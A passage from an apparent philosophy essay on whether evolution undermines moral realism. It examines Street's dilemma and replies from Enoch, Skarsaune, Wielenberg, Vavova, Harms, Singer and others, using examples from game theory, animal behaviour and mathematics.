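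Visible differences between people can make this easier. Robert Axtell, Joshua Epstein and Peyton Young simulated bargaining between agents who carried a meaningless label, such as a colour, and who remembered how agents with each label had behaved. Sometimes agents divided things equally with others of their own colour, while one colour regularly took the larger share from the other. No agent in such a population gains by changing its demands if the others keep theirs the same.

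A naturalist's best reply is that unequal arrangements are often difficult to maintain. People resent them, work less hard and sometimes revolt, and masters have to pay for guards. Among mobile foragers, people who were treated badly could leave. Selection therefore has some tendency to favour fairness where people have roughly equal power and can choose other partners. This tendency is much weaker where people have nowhere to go, and slavery lasted for centuries in many societies despite these difficulties.

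### Generosity at home and hostility abroad

War with other groups may be what unites even a group that shares everything equally. Jung-Kyoo Choi and Samuel Bowles modelled this possibility in 2007, using small groups in prehistoric conditions. Each person in the model inherits two traits, being either altruistic or not and either parochial or tolerant. Altruists help their group to their own disadvantage. Parochial people are hostile to other groups, while tolerant people benefit from peaceful exchange with them.

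Peaceful exchange is less likely when a group contains many parochial people, and hostility sometimes leads to war. Parochial altruists do the fighting, because they are hostile to the enemy and willing to take risks for their own side. Groups with more of them tend to win, and the winners' descendants replace some of the losers.

Choi and Bowles found that neither altruism nor parochialism did well alone. Tolerant altruists lost out to members of their own groups who took the benefits without contributing. Parochial people who weren't altruists missed the gains from exchange and did not help to win wars. But the two traits could spread together, because parochialism led to wars and parochial altruists won them. Simulated populations spent most of their time in one of two states: either parochial altruists and war were both common, or most people were tolerant and selfish and the groups usually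 lived in peace.

If something like this happened, the process that made people willing to sacrifice for their group also produced the bias against outsiders that Street used against the tracking account. Faria and Campos (2021) argue in *Social Evolution as Moral Truth Tracking in Natural Law* that adaptive moral rules can represent objective moral truths. A view of this kind makes it hard to say what was wrong with hostility to outsiders in groups that gained from it.

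The model shows only that generosity and hostility could have evolved together. Its results depend on how often prehistoric groups fought and how much winning affected reproduction, and archaeologists disagree about both. Reciprocity and partner choice can also produce cooperation without war, so generosity could have evolved without hostility.

A naturalist can also say that hostile groups are mistaken about cooperation itself. Two groups that fight over a river could both gain by sharing it, and a norm that prevents this is false by the standard of a larger group that includes both. This reply works well when the groups are similarly strong and expect to remain neighbours, since they are then in much the same position as the two farmers. But if one group can take the whole river at little risk, it may gain more by fighting than by sharing. Sterelny and Fraser also usually describe moral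 facts in terms of cooperation within a group, which leaves open why the relevant group should include both sides.

### Beings with nothing to offer

The reply does not help with beings who can neither return a favour nor punish an injury. In 1751 David Hume imagined rational creatures who lived among humans but were too weak ever to resist them or make them feel the effects of their resentment. He thought that common humanity would require us to treat these creatures gently, but that we would owe them nothing as a matter of justice. Sterelny and Fraser say that their view resembles the philosopher David Gauthier's in treating morality as a form of prudence. Gauthier accepted that animals and the unborn fall outside a morality based on mutual advantage.

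Future people are a clear case. If a town buries poisonous waste in containers that will leak in 500 years, the victims can't refuse to trade with the town or damage its reputation while anyone responsible is alive. In the repeated game, the chance that they will return a favour is zero. Residents who falsely believed that the town owed the victims nothing would be no less successful.

Animals sometimes respond to how people treat them. If a farmer beats her horse, it may work badly, so she benefits from knowing how to handle it. But a hen in a crowded cage may lay plenty of eggs even if she suffers all her life, and her owner then loses nothing by ignoring the suffering.

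Naturalists have several ways to extend their accounts to beings who can't bargain. People care about their own children and grandchildren, so a stable agreement between adults will protect some people who can't yet bargain. On Copp's theory, a society that will last for generations may need a code that preserves soil and water for its future members. Kindness to animals could also make someone a more attractive partner in cooperation, since a man who kicks a stray dog might treat people badly too.

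These replies extend protection quite far, but they make it depend on the interests of people who already have bargaining power. If everyone liked watching dogfights and trusted one another no less for it, the rule against cruelty would prevent no harm to cooperation. A society's code would also protect future people only as far as the society's own needs required, so it might allow the society to poison a distant country's descendants.

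A naturalist could give up the idea that all moral facts are about cooperation. Sterelny and Fraser claim only that cooperation is one important part of the history of moral thinking. The sympathy that helps people get along with partners can also make them care about a hen or a stranger's grandchildren, and that response might be correct for reasons unrelated to cooperation. But then the success of cooperators would not explain why it was correct.

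Cooperation therefore mainly rewards moral knowledge about how to treat people who can help or harm us. A slave owner in ancient Rome might have had an accurate and detailed understanding of what he owed to other slave owners. He needed to keep his promises to them, repay his debts and avoid a reputation for cheating. He did not need to know that he also owed something to his slaves, as long as he could force them to work.

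## Whether what promotes survival coincides with what is good

The Roman slave owner's moral beliefs were reliable only where other people could make him regret his mistakes. Some realists think that selection could have led people to a wider range of moral truths without favouring beliefs for being true, as long as what helped our ancestors survive also happened to be good.

In 1696, Gottfried Leibniz used an example of two clocks to explain how mind and body could agree without affecting each other. The clocks are in separate rooms but always show the same time. A wire might connect them, or a servant might keep correcting them. Even without either, they could agree because one clockmaker built both well and set them to the same time. Leibniz called this last arrangement a pre-established harmony.

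In a third-factor explanation, moral beliefs match moral facts as these clocks match each other, because something else accounts for both, without the facts causing the beliefs. Brosnan's argument about the barometer has this structure. Non-naturalists have the most to gain from such an explanation, because they usually think that moral facts cause nothing.

### Survival, pleasure and rights

The philosopher David Enoch is a non-naturalist who accepts, in *The epistemological challenge to metanormative realism* (2010), that realists owe an account of how people have access to moral truths. The blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2010) summarises his answer, which has four steps:

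1. Survival is at least somewhat good.
2. Things that help creatures to survive are therefore usually good to some extent.
3. Selection led our ancestors to value things that helped them to survive.
4. Our ancestors therefore tended to value things that were good.

Selection made people value food, for example, because food keeps them alive, and food is good because survival is good. Enoch's argument requires only that people have enough true beliefs to improve the rest by reasoning. He doesn't need to say that survival is the highest good, or that people are right about everything they value. Some luck remains, since nothing in the argument explains why survival is good rather than bad. But Enoch can say that one coincidence is easier to accept than thousands of separate ones.

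In *Darwin and Moral Realism*, Skarsaune assumes that a person's pleasure is usually good for her and her pain usually bad for her. Selection made people enjoy things that helped them reproduce, such as nutritious food and high standing in the group. People pursue what they enjoy and come to judge it good. If the assumption is true, these judgements tend to be true.

This explanation would work for creatures with very different tastes. Koalas eat eucalyptus leaves that would make a human ill, and an intelligent koala that enjoyed them would be right to think that eating them was good for it. Skarsaune says that selection made certain things good by making them pleasant, rather than by leading creatures to notice values that were already there.

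Skarsaune also considers what follows if his premise is false. A headache would then usually be no reason to take an aspirin, and having an anaesthetic for root-canal surgery would usually be no better than going without. So many ordinary beliefs would be false that a realist should expect people to be badly mistaken about value. He concludes that Street's dilemma does no extra damage to realism in either case. This defence is clever, but it doesn't establish whether the premise is true.

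This account also seems to make some beliefs true for the wrong reason. A father who enjoys seeing his daughter thrive will judge that her welfare is good. If the account is right, selection has made his pleasure in her welfare good, but he probably thinks her welfare matters because of what it means for her.

Erik Wielenberg's version, also from 2010, concerns rights. He assumes that any creature with certain mental abilities has rights, such as a right not to be killed for fun. To believe that she has rights, a creature must be able to think about herself and about what others may do to her, and he takes the abilities this requires to be enough for having rights. So anyone who believes that she has rights is correct. Natural selection produced these abilities, and it may also have favoured the belief, since creatures who thought that others had no right to attack them probably resisted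 more firmly.

| | Third factor | Why people hold the belief | Moral assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enoch | Helping survival | Selection made people value what helped them to survive | Survival is at least somewhat good |
| Skarsaune | Pleasure and pain | People judge what they enjoy to be good and what hurts to be bad | Pleasure is usually good and pain usually bad for the one who feels it |
| Wielenberg | Certain mental abilities | The abilities make it possible to believe that one has rights | Creatures with these abilities have rights |

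Wielenberg's argument gives the strongest guarantee but covers the fewest beliefs. It implies that a king who thinks he has some rights is correct, but it doesn't imply that he may tax his subjects without asking them. *Wielenberg on Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, an article on the Christian website Moral Apologetics, objects that he relies on wide agreement that these abilities bring rights, and that a sceptic could say selection produced this agreement too.

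### Street on pain

Street argues that physical pain is a hard case for realists, though many of them regard it as their best example of something that is bad whatever anyone thinks about it. She considers only the claim that a person's own pain gives that person a reason to stop it, because she thinks that if realism fails for this claim, it will also fail for claims about other people's pain.

Some patients report that after taking certain drugs they still have the same sensation but no longer mind it. Street asks whether a sensation like that is still a pain.

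Suppose the realist says that the sensation of a broken bone is bad even for someone who likes it. Street imagines a drug that makes a patient enjoy the sensation of his broken leg. The patient still has good reasons to let the leg heal, since he wants to walk. But the realist has to add that the sensation itself gives him a reason to stop it, even though he likes it, which is hard to believe. Street's original dilemma also returns. If creatures could have liked the feeling of breaking bones, we need to explain why they don't. Creatures who sought it out would have left few descendants, and this explanation doesn't depend on the feeling being bad.

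The realist could instead say that a sensation is a pain only if the creature minds it. Street counts minding a sensation as an evaluative attitude, so she concludes that the badness of pain depends on attitudes after all.

Skarsaune replies that this argument treats several different states as one. A dog with a broken leg dislikes the feeling and tries to make it stop, but it probably has no beliefs about what is bad or what it has reason to do. On Skarsaune's definition, a realist holds only that the badness of pain is independent of what anyone believes or judges about it. Realists such as Derek Parfit and Thomas Nagel never claimed that the badness of pain was independent of whether creatures dislike it.

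Street's own example of Hitler supports the realist, since she accepts that a realist can call Hitler depraved even though his depravity depended on what he valued. A realist can likewise hold that it is bad for a creature to have a sensation it hates, and that this principle is true whatever anyone thinks of it.

Realists and constructivists still disagree about a man Parfit imagined, who cares about pain as other people do, except that he is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday, although he will hate the agony when it comes. A realist can say that he has a reason to avoid the agony whatever he now thinks. A constructivist who bases his reasons on his present attitudes has to say that he may have none, if his indifference would survive reflection. The realist's answer is more natural, but selection would have made it feel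 natural whether or not it was true, because people who didn't care about next week's pain would not have survived long.

### Whether the explanation is circular

Enoch, Skarsaune and Wielenberg each assume a moral truth to explain how people could have come to believe moral truths. In *Debunking Evolutionary Debunking*, Vavova quotes Street's complaint that such assumptions are "trivially question-begging". In *The Limits of Rational Belief Revision*, Vavova compares them to a patient's reply to an optometrist who warns him he may be colour-blind. The patient points to a chair and says that it is blue and looks blue to him, so his eyes must be fine.

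We can test the charge by imagining another species that makes the same argument. Nazca boobies are seabirds that often lay two eggs. If both hatch, the elder chick usually pushes the younger out of the nest within days, and it dies. Suppose that boobies evolved into intelligent creatures who thought that every first-hatched chick had a duty to kill its sibling. When a debunker challenged this belief, their philosophers could answer:

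1. It is at least somewhat good for the first-hatched to get rid of a rival.
2. Selection favoured first-hatched chicks who valued doing so, because they got all the food.
3. Selection therefore led boobies to value something good.

They could also copy Wielenberg by saying that hatching first gives a chick the sole right to the nest and leads it to believe that it has this right. Any chick with the belief would then be correct.

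These premises would seem as obvious to the boobies as the goodness of survival seems to us. If intelligent creatures of every kind ought to spare their siblings, the boobies are wrong, yet they can still offer an explanation of why their beliefs match the moral facts. Such an explanation shows that moral beliefs could be true without a miracle, provided that the explanation's own moral premise is true. Being able to give one is therefore not evidence that the beliefs are true.

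Skarsaune's premise is harder for the boobies to use. If the elder chick enjoys the killing, that pleasure may be good for it. But the premise also implies that the younger chick's pain is bad for it, so a booby who accepted the premise would have some reason to object to the killing.

Vavova thinks the charge of circularity would discredit far more than morality. People can test their eyes against their ears, but nobody can test all the senses without using at least one of them. If people set aside everything they have learned by perception, they lose evolutionary biology along with their beliefs about tables and tigers. A rule that rejects moral beliefs because people can't support them without other moral beliefs would therefore also reject all factual beliefs about the world, for reasons unrelated to evolution.

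She thinks the debunker should instead have to show that moral beliefs are probably mistaken. This requires Gap, the premise that adaptive and true moral beliefs differ. People accept Gap partly because they think, for example, that racial discrimination is wrong even if it was once adaptive to be suspicious of people who looked different. The debunker can't use examples like this if all moral assumptions are forbidden, but if the debunker allows such assumptions, the realist can assume that pain is bad and use that belief to correct others.

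A debunker might say that she doesn't need Gap because selection is as unrelated to moral truth as a lottery. Vavova considers someone who draws a name from a hat to find out who the nineteenth American president was. He can tell that he will probably get the wrong answer even if he knows nothing about the presidents. Vavova answers that he can tell this only because he already knows that the slips have no connection with who held the office. The debunker can't simply assume that fitness and moral truth are unconnected in the same way.

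The reply that what promotes survival coincides with what is good works better for naturalists than for non-naturalists. A non-naturalist who says that moral facts cause nothing can't claim that those facts shape our moral beliefs, either directly or through some process that keeps correcting them. He has to argue that our beliefs match the facts because selection favoured beliefs that promote survival, and survival is good. But his evidence that survival is good is itself a moral belief, which selection would have given him whether or not it was true.

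It is also easier to find independent support for perceptions than for evolved moral beliefs. A stick half under water looks bent but feels straight. Because sight and touch work in different ways, they can disagree, so their agreement is evidence that both are right. The belief that pain is bad fits well with the belief that survival is good, but selection would have produced both, so their agreement adds little support to either.

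Vavova acknowledges that her argument answers the debunker without showing that our moral beliefs are true. Booby philosophers could use it too. But she also argues that disagreement is less worrying when the two sides share very little. A person who disagrees about abortion with a friend who shares most of his other moral views has a good way to discover that he is wrong, which he lacks with a psychopath who disagrees about everything. How much the boobies should trouble us would then depend on what else they believed. They should trouble us more if they thought that pain was bad and promises mattered, because we would have shared beliefs from which to discuss the rest.

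### Moral truth as what a signal evolved to indicate

The philosopher William Harms proposed a way to avoid the coincidence. In *Adaptation and Moral Realism* (2000), he argued that evolutionary history determines what makes a moral claim true.

Animal signals illustrate Harms's proposal. When a vervet monkey sees an eagle, it gives a particular call, and other vervets look up or run into the bushes. Such calls persisted because they often occurred when there was an eagle, and hiding from eagles saves lives. So on Harms's view, the call is true when there is an eagle. If a young monkey gives the call for a falling leaf, the call is false, even if every monkey hides.

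Suppose that "you owe him a share" worked in a similar way among our ancestors. Saying it made people share food, and sharing helped them when the man was likely to share with them later. The claim would then be true when he was likely to do so and false otherwise. Artiga, who also relied on teleosemantics, suggested that moral judgements might have evolved because they were often true. For Harms, how moral judgements evolved determines what makes them true.

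Harms can therefore answer Street's objection that naturalists have to rely on evolved moral judgements to work out which natural facts are the moral ones. He can use biology and a general theory of meaning instead.

It may be hard to work out what a signal evolved to indicate, though. Frogs snap at flies and at other small dark things that move, and philosophers disagree about whether the frog's brain represents a fly or a small dark thing. The judgement that cheating is wrong might similarly indicate that cheats lose their partners, or that cheating weakens the group. If nobody ever finds out about the cheating, the cheat keeps their partners but can still weaken the group, and this is the kind of case in which someone might wonder whether cheating is wrong.

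Harms also accepts that his account makes moral truth relative to a species and its history. If the boobies' sense of duty evolved to indicate that a rival was eating the food, a first-hatched booby who says "I ought to kill my sibling" may be saying something true.

It is doubtful whether a truth of this kind has any authority over what people do. In *Robust Metanormative Realism*, a thesis on Enoch's view, Swaine-Jameson (2022) distinguishes formal from authoritative normativity. Club rules are a standard example of the formal kind. A member who wears the wrong tie has broken a rule, but he can sensibly ask whether he has any reason to care. Harms has shown at most that moral claims can be correct by some standard, and people can ask the same question about that standard.

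Harms could reply that people do care, because moral signals evolved to move them, but signals move the boobies as well. Suppose a woman feels she ought to avenge an insult, and learns that this judgement is true in Harms's sense because revenge once kept rivals away. She has learned something about her ancestors, but she could still reasonably decide to forgive.

Other realists may have a similar problem. Clarke-Doane (2026), in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, argues that knowing many objective truths about what we ought to do would not settle what to do. If he is right, non-naturalists can't object that only Harms's account leaves open what to do. Most of them would answer that the moral facts they believe in are reasons by nature, unlike the evolutionary history of a signal.

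### Where fitness and value part

Selection can correct a forager's beliefs about plants, because mistakes make people ill. A third-factor explanation accounts for a match between moral beliefs and moral facts, but it provides no similar pressure to restore the match when it fails. Selection still changes moral beliefs, but towards the useful ones, and it will remove a true belief if a false one is more useful.

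Suppose a species faces 100 yes-or-no moral questions, and the useful answer is also the true one for 60 of them. If selection leads its members to give the useful answer 90 percent of the time, they will get 54 of those 60 right. They will get only 4 of the other 40 right, although they would get about 20 by guessing. Stronger selection would raise their accuracy on the 60 and lower it on the 40, so it matters which questions are in which group.

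Enoch's premise that survival is "at least somewhat good" only partly supports partiality to relatives. If survival is good, a mother is right to think that her child's life is worth protecting. But a stranger's child also benefits from surviving, and the premise gives no reason to think that it benefits less. Suppose she can rescue either her own child or five children she has never met. Selection favours rescuing her own, whereas the goodness of survival, taken alone, favours rescuing the five. Most people think that she may save her own child, and they may be right. To defend them, a realist needs a further premise about what parents owe their children, and an explanation of how people came to know it. Enoch's premise is too vague to determine how much more a parent may do for her own child than for a stranger's.

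What promotes survival differs more clearly from what is good when people harm outsiders. Raiders who kill their neighbours and take their land may increase their fitness by believing they did nothing wrong. But the neighbours' survival was good too, and their pain was bad for them, so the premises that Enoch and Skarsaune use to defend moral knowledge count against the raiders' belief.

Skarsaune accepts that selection may have pushed people away from the truth in cases like this. He thinks the damage is limited because selection influences these beliefs less than beliefs about food, health and happiness, and he points out that most people he knows reject the idea that outsiders deserve worse treatment. That is a small and unusual sample, since for most of history very few people objected to enslaving foreigners. People may also go on favouring their own group after they have rejected the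 idea. Vavova mentions a study in which American employers preferred job applicants with stereotypically white names to applicants with stereotypically black names and otherwise identical CVs. She notes that we can recognise this as a mistake without knowing anything about its evolutionary origin, because we already think that a name is irrelevant to how well someone will do a job. People who correct the bias are relying on other moral beliefs, not on selection.

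These explanations barely cover animal suffering. Skarsaune's premise implies that a hen's pain is bad for the hen. He separates this from the claim that her pain gives everyone a reason to prevent it, and a farmer could accept the first claim and deny the second. Selection made the farmer suffer when he burned his own hand, but it did much less to make him care what happened to a hen, as long as she stayed healthy enough to lay. Wielenberg's argument doesn't cover her either, because she has no beliefs about rights. She may have rights on some other basis, but he hasn't explained how people would know.

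If Enoch's premise covers reproductive success as well as survival, as he allows, it can even imply that something is good when it is bad. Chickens descend from a wild bird of the Asian forests and now number more than 20 billion, so few birds have ever reproduced so successfully. But most of them live in crowded sheds, and farmers have bred those raised for meat to grow so fast that many can hardly walk.

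## Whether reasoning that evolved for other purposes can reach moral truth

People can work out that the success of chickens as a species has been bad for most chickens. They can count the birds, visit the sheds and notice that having many descendants is not the same as having a good life, although noticing this never helped anyone's ancestors to have more children. Some realists conclude that people can discover moral truths by reasoning, even if selection never favoured them for doing so.

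### The by-product argument

Our ancestors benefited from being able to reason about tracks, tools and other people's plans, but not from knowing that there are infinitely many prime numbers. Yet Euclid, whose brain was much like theirs, proved this about 2,300 years ago. His talent for proof was a by-product of abilities that selection favoured for other reasons. If people can discover truths about prime numbers through general reasoning, perhaps they can discover moral truths the same way. Cofnas (2020), in *Evolutionary Explanations and the Debunking of Moral Beliefs*, describes this as the typical realist view.

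Parfit makes the stronger claim that selection directly favoured the ability to respond to reasons, as it favoured speed in cheetahs. In his later version, which is closer to the by-product argument, our ancestors needed to respond to reasons for belief, such as fresh tracks that showed deer were near, and the same ability let their descendants recognise unrelated truths.

In 2012 a cheetah called Sarah ran 100 metres in under six seconds while chasing a toy at an American zoo. Cheetahs' speed evolved for catching gazelles, but it worked just as well on the toy because running after either is the same task, whereas it would not have helped Sarah to swim. The by-product argument therefore depends on whether working out what one ought to do is the same kind of task as working out where the deer are.

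Street thinks the argument only postpones her dilemma. If the ability that selection favoured had nothing to do with moral truth, it would be an astonishing coincidence that it also allowed people to grasp moral truths. She thinks grasping them would take a sophisticated and specialised ability, and compares the suggestion that it arose by accident to the suggestion that the human eye did. If the ability that selection favoured already included some basic grasp of moral truth, realists have to explain where that grasp came from, which returns them to the tracking account. People can do astrophysics, she says, because it extends a more basic ability to understand physical surroundings, which selection favoured.

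Sophisticated abilities sometimes arise without selection for them. Writing is about 5,000 years old, too recent for humans to have evolved to read, yet most adults read effortlessly using parts of the brain that evolved for seeing and speaking. But people designed scripts that human eyes and brains could cope with, whereas nobody designed moral truths to suit human minds, if realists are right.

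A defender of the by-product argument can also deny that people need a special moral faculty, and say that they find moral truths with the same reasoning they use for everything else. That is a fair answer to the comparison with the eye, but it leaves the problem that reasoning needs premises. Shafer-Landau (2012), in *Evolutionary Debunking, Moral Realism and Moral Knowledge*, notes that selection gave people the brains to do chemistry without pushing them towards particular beliefs about it. Debunkers claim that selection did push people towards particular moral beliefs.

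An evolved bias doesn't always keep people from the truth. In 1980 psychologists found that many American students expected a ball shot out of a coiled tube to keep curving after it came out. People's untrained sense of how things move is good enough for throwing stones but gets this case wrong, and physicists corrected the mistake because they could watch where the ball went.

### The case for universal benevolence

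Some realists think that evolution did not push us towards believing one important moral principle, the principle of universal benevolence. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick held that, from the point of view of the universe, one person's good matters no more than anyone else's. He concluded that a rational person should promote everyone's good impartially, as the principle requires.

Sidgwick also thought it was rational for people to do what was best for themselves. He could not say which principle a rational person should follow when the two conflict, a problem he called the dualism of practical reason. Hauskeller explains in *Lazari-Radek and Singer on the Objectivity of Ethics* (2015) that the dualism kept Sidgwick from concluding that impartiality was the only rational answer.

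De Lazari-Radek and Singer (2012), in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, use evolution to break the tie. They suggest that we can trust a moral intuition if it meets three conditions:

- It still seems self-evident after careful reflection.
- Other careful thinkers have reached it independently.
- There is no plausible explanation of it as the result of evolution, or of some other process that doesn't track truth.

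Selection explains why people care more about themselves and their families than about strangers, so egoism and partiality fail the third condition. Universal benevolence seems to pass it, since neither kin selection nor reciprocity favours making sacrifices for distant strangers. De Lazari-Radek and Singer conclude that people know the principle through reason. They suggest that selection may not have removed the ability to grasp moral truths, despite its disadvantages, because people without it would also have lacked other reasoning abilities that helped them survive.

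There is some evidence that thinkers have reached similar moral conclusions independently. In the fifth century BC the Chinese philosopher Mozi argued that people should care for other families and states as they care for their own. But in the following century Mencius, another careful thinker, condemned this view, saying it amounted to having no father. Sidgwick himself found egoism as self-evident as benevolence.

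It is also hard to be sure that selection played no part in the belief. Shafer-Landau accepts that concern for distant people and kindness to small animals don't look adaptive, and says realists could use these beliefs to check ones that selection did influence. But he points out that selection may have produced them indirectly. Sympathy that evolved because it made people look after children might extend to a stranger's child or a puppy. He also criticises Singer for claiming that evolution doesn't explain the intuition that it is bad for a person to be killed. People who strongly dislike death are more likely to stay alive, and Singer usually attributes beliefs to evolution on no more evidence than this.

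Kahane (2014) raises the further problem that universal benevolence requires people to promote everyone's good, which they can't do without some idea of what is good. The obvious candidate is that suffering is bad, but selection explains that belief at least as easily as it explains partiality. If an evolutionary explanation is enough to discredit partiality, it also discredits the belief that suffering is bad, and benevolent people no longer know what to prevent. If the belief about suffering can be defended despite its origin, then an evolutionary origin isn't enough to discredit partiality either.

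One could answer that people know their own suffering is bad because they feel it, whereas nobody feels that their own child matters more from the point of view of the universe. But many parents would say their child's importance is as obvious to them as anything they feel. De Lazari-Radek and Singer would then have to argue that only one of these experiences reveals a moral truth, and they couldn't rely on evolution to show this. Crisp (2025), in an article also called *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, still finds impartial reasons more secure than egoistic ones, partly because of puzzles about what makes someone the same person over time. He is more sceptical overall, citing disagreement between equally able thinkers.

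### Whether reflection can correct its own starting points

Street's opponents argue that reflection can correct for selection's influence on moral judgements, as a compass lets a sailor correct for wind and tide. Her main objection is that people can only test evaluative judgements against other evaluative judgements. If selection corrupted most of the judgements people start with, it also corrupted the ones they use as tests.

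Her conclusion depends heavily on how bad the starting points are. Suppose several of a woman's judgements bear on the same moral question, each has the same chance of being right, and their mistakes are independent. If she goes with the majority, her chance of being right is as follows.

| Judgements that bear on the question | If each is right 60% of the time | If each is right 40% of the time |
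|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 3 | 65% | 35% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

Making a person's moral judgements fit together improves them if most were right to begin with, and makes them worse if most were wrong. Street's reply therefore succeeds only if she is justified in saying that people's starting judgements are mostly wrong. She thinks realists must accept this if they deny any connection between selection and moral truth, but realists such as Enoch and Skarsaune argue that there is a connection.

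The mistakes are unlikely to be independent, though. If one evolved bias lies behind all eleven judgements, they will be right or wrong together, and their agreement is no stronger evidence than a single judgement.

Moral reflection has led some people to condemn slavery and others to defend extending it. In 1516 the Spanish priest Bartolomé de las Casas, who campaigned against the enslavement of Native Americans, proposed bringing in African slaves to replace them. He later decided that enslaving Africans was just as unjust and regretted his advice. In the 1850s the Virginian lawyer George Fitzhugh also disliked applying different principles to different races, but he thought slavery was good for black workers and concluded that it would be good for white ones too. Both men made their views more consistent, but the need for consistency did not determine which of their beliefs they should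 change.

Better factual knowledge helps more reliably. Until the 1980s many doctors operated on newborn babies with little or no anaesthetic, partly because they believed that babies hardly felt pain. Once research had shown otherwise, they didn't need new values to see that they should change what they did. But such knowledge corrects only judgements that rest on a factual mistake, so it can't correct those of a man who knows that foreigners feel pain and doesn't care.

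Cofnas objects that Street gives six examples but never shows that all moral reasoning starts from evolved judgements, and that she denies without argument that reason could supply other premises. He also doubts that people's moral beliefs would follow their impulses as closely as she suggests. Some evidence suggests that male chimpanzees routinely kill infants so that the mothers will mate with them. Humans may have inherited a similar impulse, yet no society permits men to act on it. Sidgwick had made a similar point about Darwin's imaginary bees, remarking that "a superior bee" would look for a milder solution to its population problem. Darwin was less confident, and pointed out that many human societies had dealt with the same problem by killing baby girls.

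These examples show that people can condemn an impulse that selection gave them, but a realist must also show that they do so by discovering a moral truth. Mothers, fathers and older children all have evolved reasons to object to infanticide, as Cofnas says, so they could have agreed to forbid it without discovering a moral truth. Street similarly argues that people who reject their bias against outsiders may simply be correcting one evolved attitude with another.

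### Whether the same objection threatens logic

Vavova's point about the senses applies to logic too, because nobody can test logic without using it. If that discredited logic, it would discredit Street's own argument too. She says that science is different because people's starting beliefs about the world need not have been mostly wrong, and much the same seems true of simple logic. In an ancient story, a hunting dog reaches a point where the path divides into three. It sniffs two of the paths, finds no scent and runs down the third without sniffing it. A dog that reasoned this way would catch more prey than one that drew the opposite conclusion.

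Street says in a note that she thinks her dilemma also applies to realism about reasons for belief. If it does, the claim that people ought to believe what the evidence supports isn't true independently of all attitudes, and a realist might ask why anyone should then accept her argument. She can reply that her readers already care about evidence, and that this is all she needs. She imagines an alien with values completely unlike ours who accepts her argument for the same reasons she does. But she has to assume that the alien shares our standards of evidence, and she admits that this complicates matters.

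A moral realist can establish little in ethics by logic alone. The philosopher Michael Huemer suggests principles that selection probably did not distort, for example that if one thing is better than a second, and the second is better than a third, the first is better than the third. Shafer-Landau replies that no particular moral view follows from such principles, even combined with all the facts. Someone could rank his own comfort above the lives of many other people and still satisfy Huemer's principle.

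### How people might have come to believe in universal benevolence

Cofnas agrees with de Lazari-Radek and Singer that selection didn't directly produce belief in universal benevolence, but he thinks we can explain the belief without supposing that anyone discovered a truth. He compares it with the belief in an afterlife that some people form after nearly dying. Scientists don't know exactly what causes the visions these people have, but there are plausible explanations that involve only the brain, so the visions are poor evidence for an afterlife.

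Cofnas calls an account of this sort a how-possibly explanation, meaning one that combines well-supported generalisations with guesses about the circumstances. He thinks that all existing evolutionary explanations of moral belief are like this, including the ones de Lazari-Radek and Singer use to discredit partiality. If such speculative explanations can discredit a belief, a plausible one for universal benevolence is enough to discredit that as well, and if they can't, partiality hasn't been discredited either.

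Cofnas offers an explanation of how belief in the principle arose within a particular intellectual community. His account of the spread of liberal values suggests part of such an explanation. He argues that people find it easier to empathise with others as societies become richer and better at suppressing violence, and that this empathy itself has an evolutionary origin. Sidgwick lived in a rich and fairly peaceful country. Philosophers also admire simple, general principles, so one who already sympathised with strangers might well be drawn to a principle that counted everybody equally, whether or not it was true.

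Prosperity doesn't explain why Mozi argued for impartial concern, since he lived in a time of frequent war. But he defended it largely because it would stop states from attacking one another and benefit everyone. This suggests another explanation that doesn't require the principle to be true, since people who are tired of war have an interest in persuading their neighbours to be impartial.

The philosopher William FitzPatrick objects to arguments of this kind. He says a realist can also offer a possible explanation, in which people believed a moral truth because they understood it. Preferring the simpler explanation, in his view, makes sense only if there are no independent moral facts, which is the point in dispute. Cofnas answers that anyone who adds something extraordinary to an explanation has to justify adding it. This seems right as a general rule, but Cofnas accepts that it works only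 against non-naturalists, because naturalists don't add anything.

The rule may also count against realism about numbers, which faces much the same problem as non-naturalism about morality. Realists about numbers often argue that physicists can't do without them. Moral realists have no equally successful science to appeal to.

### How mathematicians check their intuitions

In 1913 Srinivasa Ramanujan, a clerk in Madras with little formal training, sent the Cambridge mathematician G. H. Hardy about 120 theorems, mostly without proofs. Ramanujan said that a goddess gave him formulas in dreams. Many of his results were correct and original, but some of his claims about prime numbers were wrong. Mathematicians could tell which were correct without knowing where his intuitions came from. *Hard Proofs and Good Reasons* (2024) makes the general point that deductive proof must finally establish mathematical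 truths, however people first come to suspect them.

*Mathematics Is Physics* (2015) accepts that selection explains simple arithmetic, since it helps to know which of two trees has more apples, but calls it puzzling to defend advanced mathematics by appealing to evolution. It argues that advanced mathematics is a side effect of general curiosity and intelligence, and that its success in physics has more to do with how networks of people organise their knowledge. If this is right, the by-product argument explains only how people are able to do mathematics, while their confidence in the results comes from checking them.

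A proof still needs axioms, and mathematicians can't prove all of them. Some axioms that seemed self-evident have turned out to be false. In 1902 Bertrand Russell wrote to the logician Gottlob Frege that one of Frege's basic principles led to a contradiction. Frege admitted within a week that this had shaken the foundations of his work.

Philosophers can find contradictions between moral principles too. In 1984 Parfit showed that some plausible assumptions imply that a vast population with lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller population with excellent lives. Hardly anyone likes this conclusion, but philosophers still disagree about whether to accept it and, if not, which assumption to reject.

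Consistency isn't enough to establish truth either, as the history of geometry shows. Euclid assumed that through any point not on a straight line there is exactly one parallel to that line. In the nineteenth century, mathematicians showed that geometries with many parallels, or none, are as consistent as his. They could study all of these geometries, but physicists needed to know which one describes the space around us. Astronomers helped them find out in 1919 by measuring how far the sun bends starlight.

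Egoism and universal benevolence each seem consistent. But a woman with one dose of medicine has to choose whether to take it or give it to a stranger who needs it more, and she can't settle the matter by measuring anything. The nearest thing to an observation in ethics is probably how pain feels to the person who has it. That feeling gives people some evidence that their own pain is bad, but it doesn't show how much a stranger's pain should count.

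Mathematics has unsettled questions too. The usual axioms neither prove nor refute the continuum hypothesis, a claim about the sizes of infinite sets, and mathematicians disagree about whether it has an answer. But people can build bridges and computers without settling it. In ethics, disagreement about basic principles affects people's everyday decisions, such as how much of their income to give away.

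### Would aliens discover utilitarianism?

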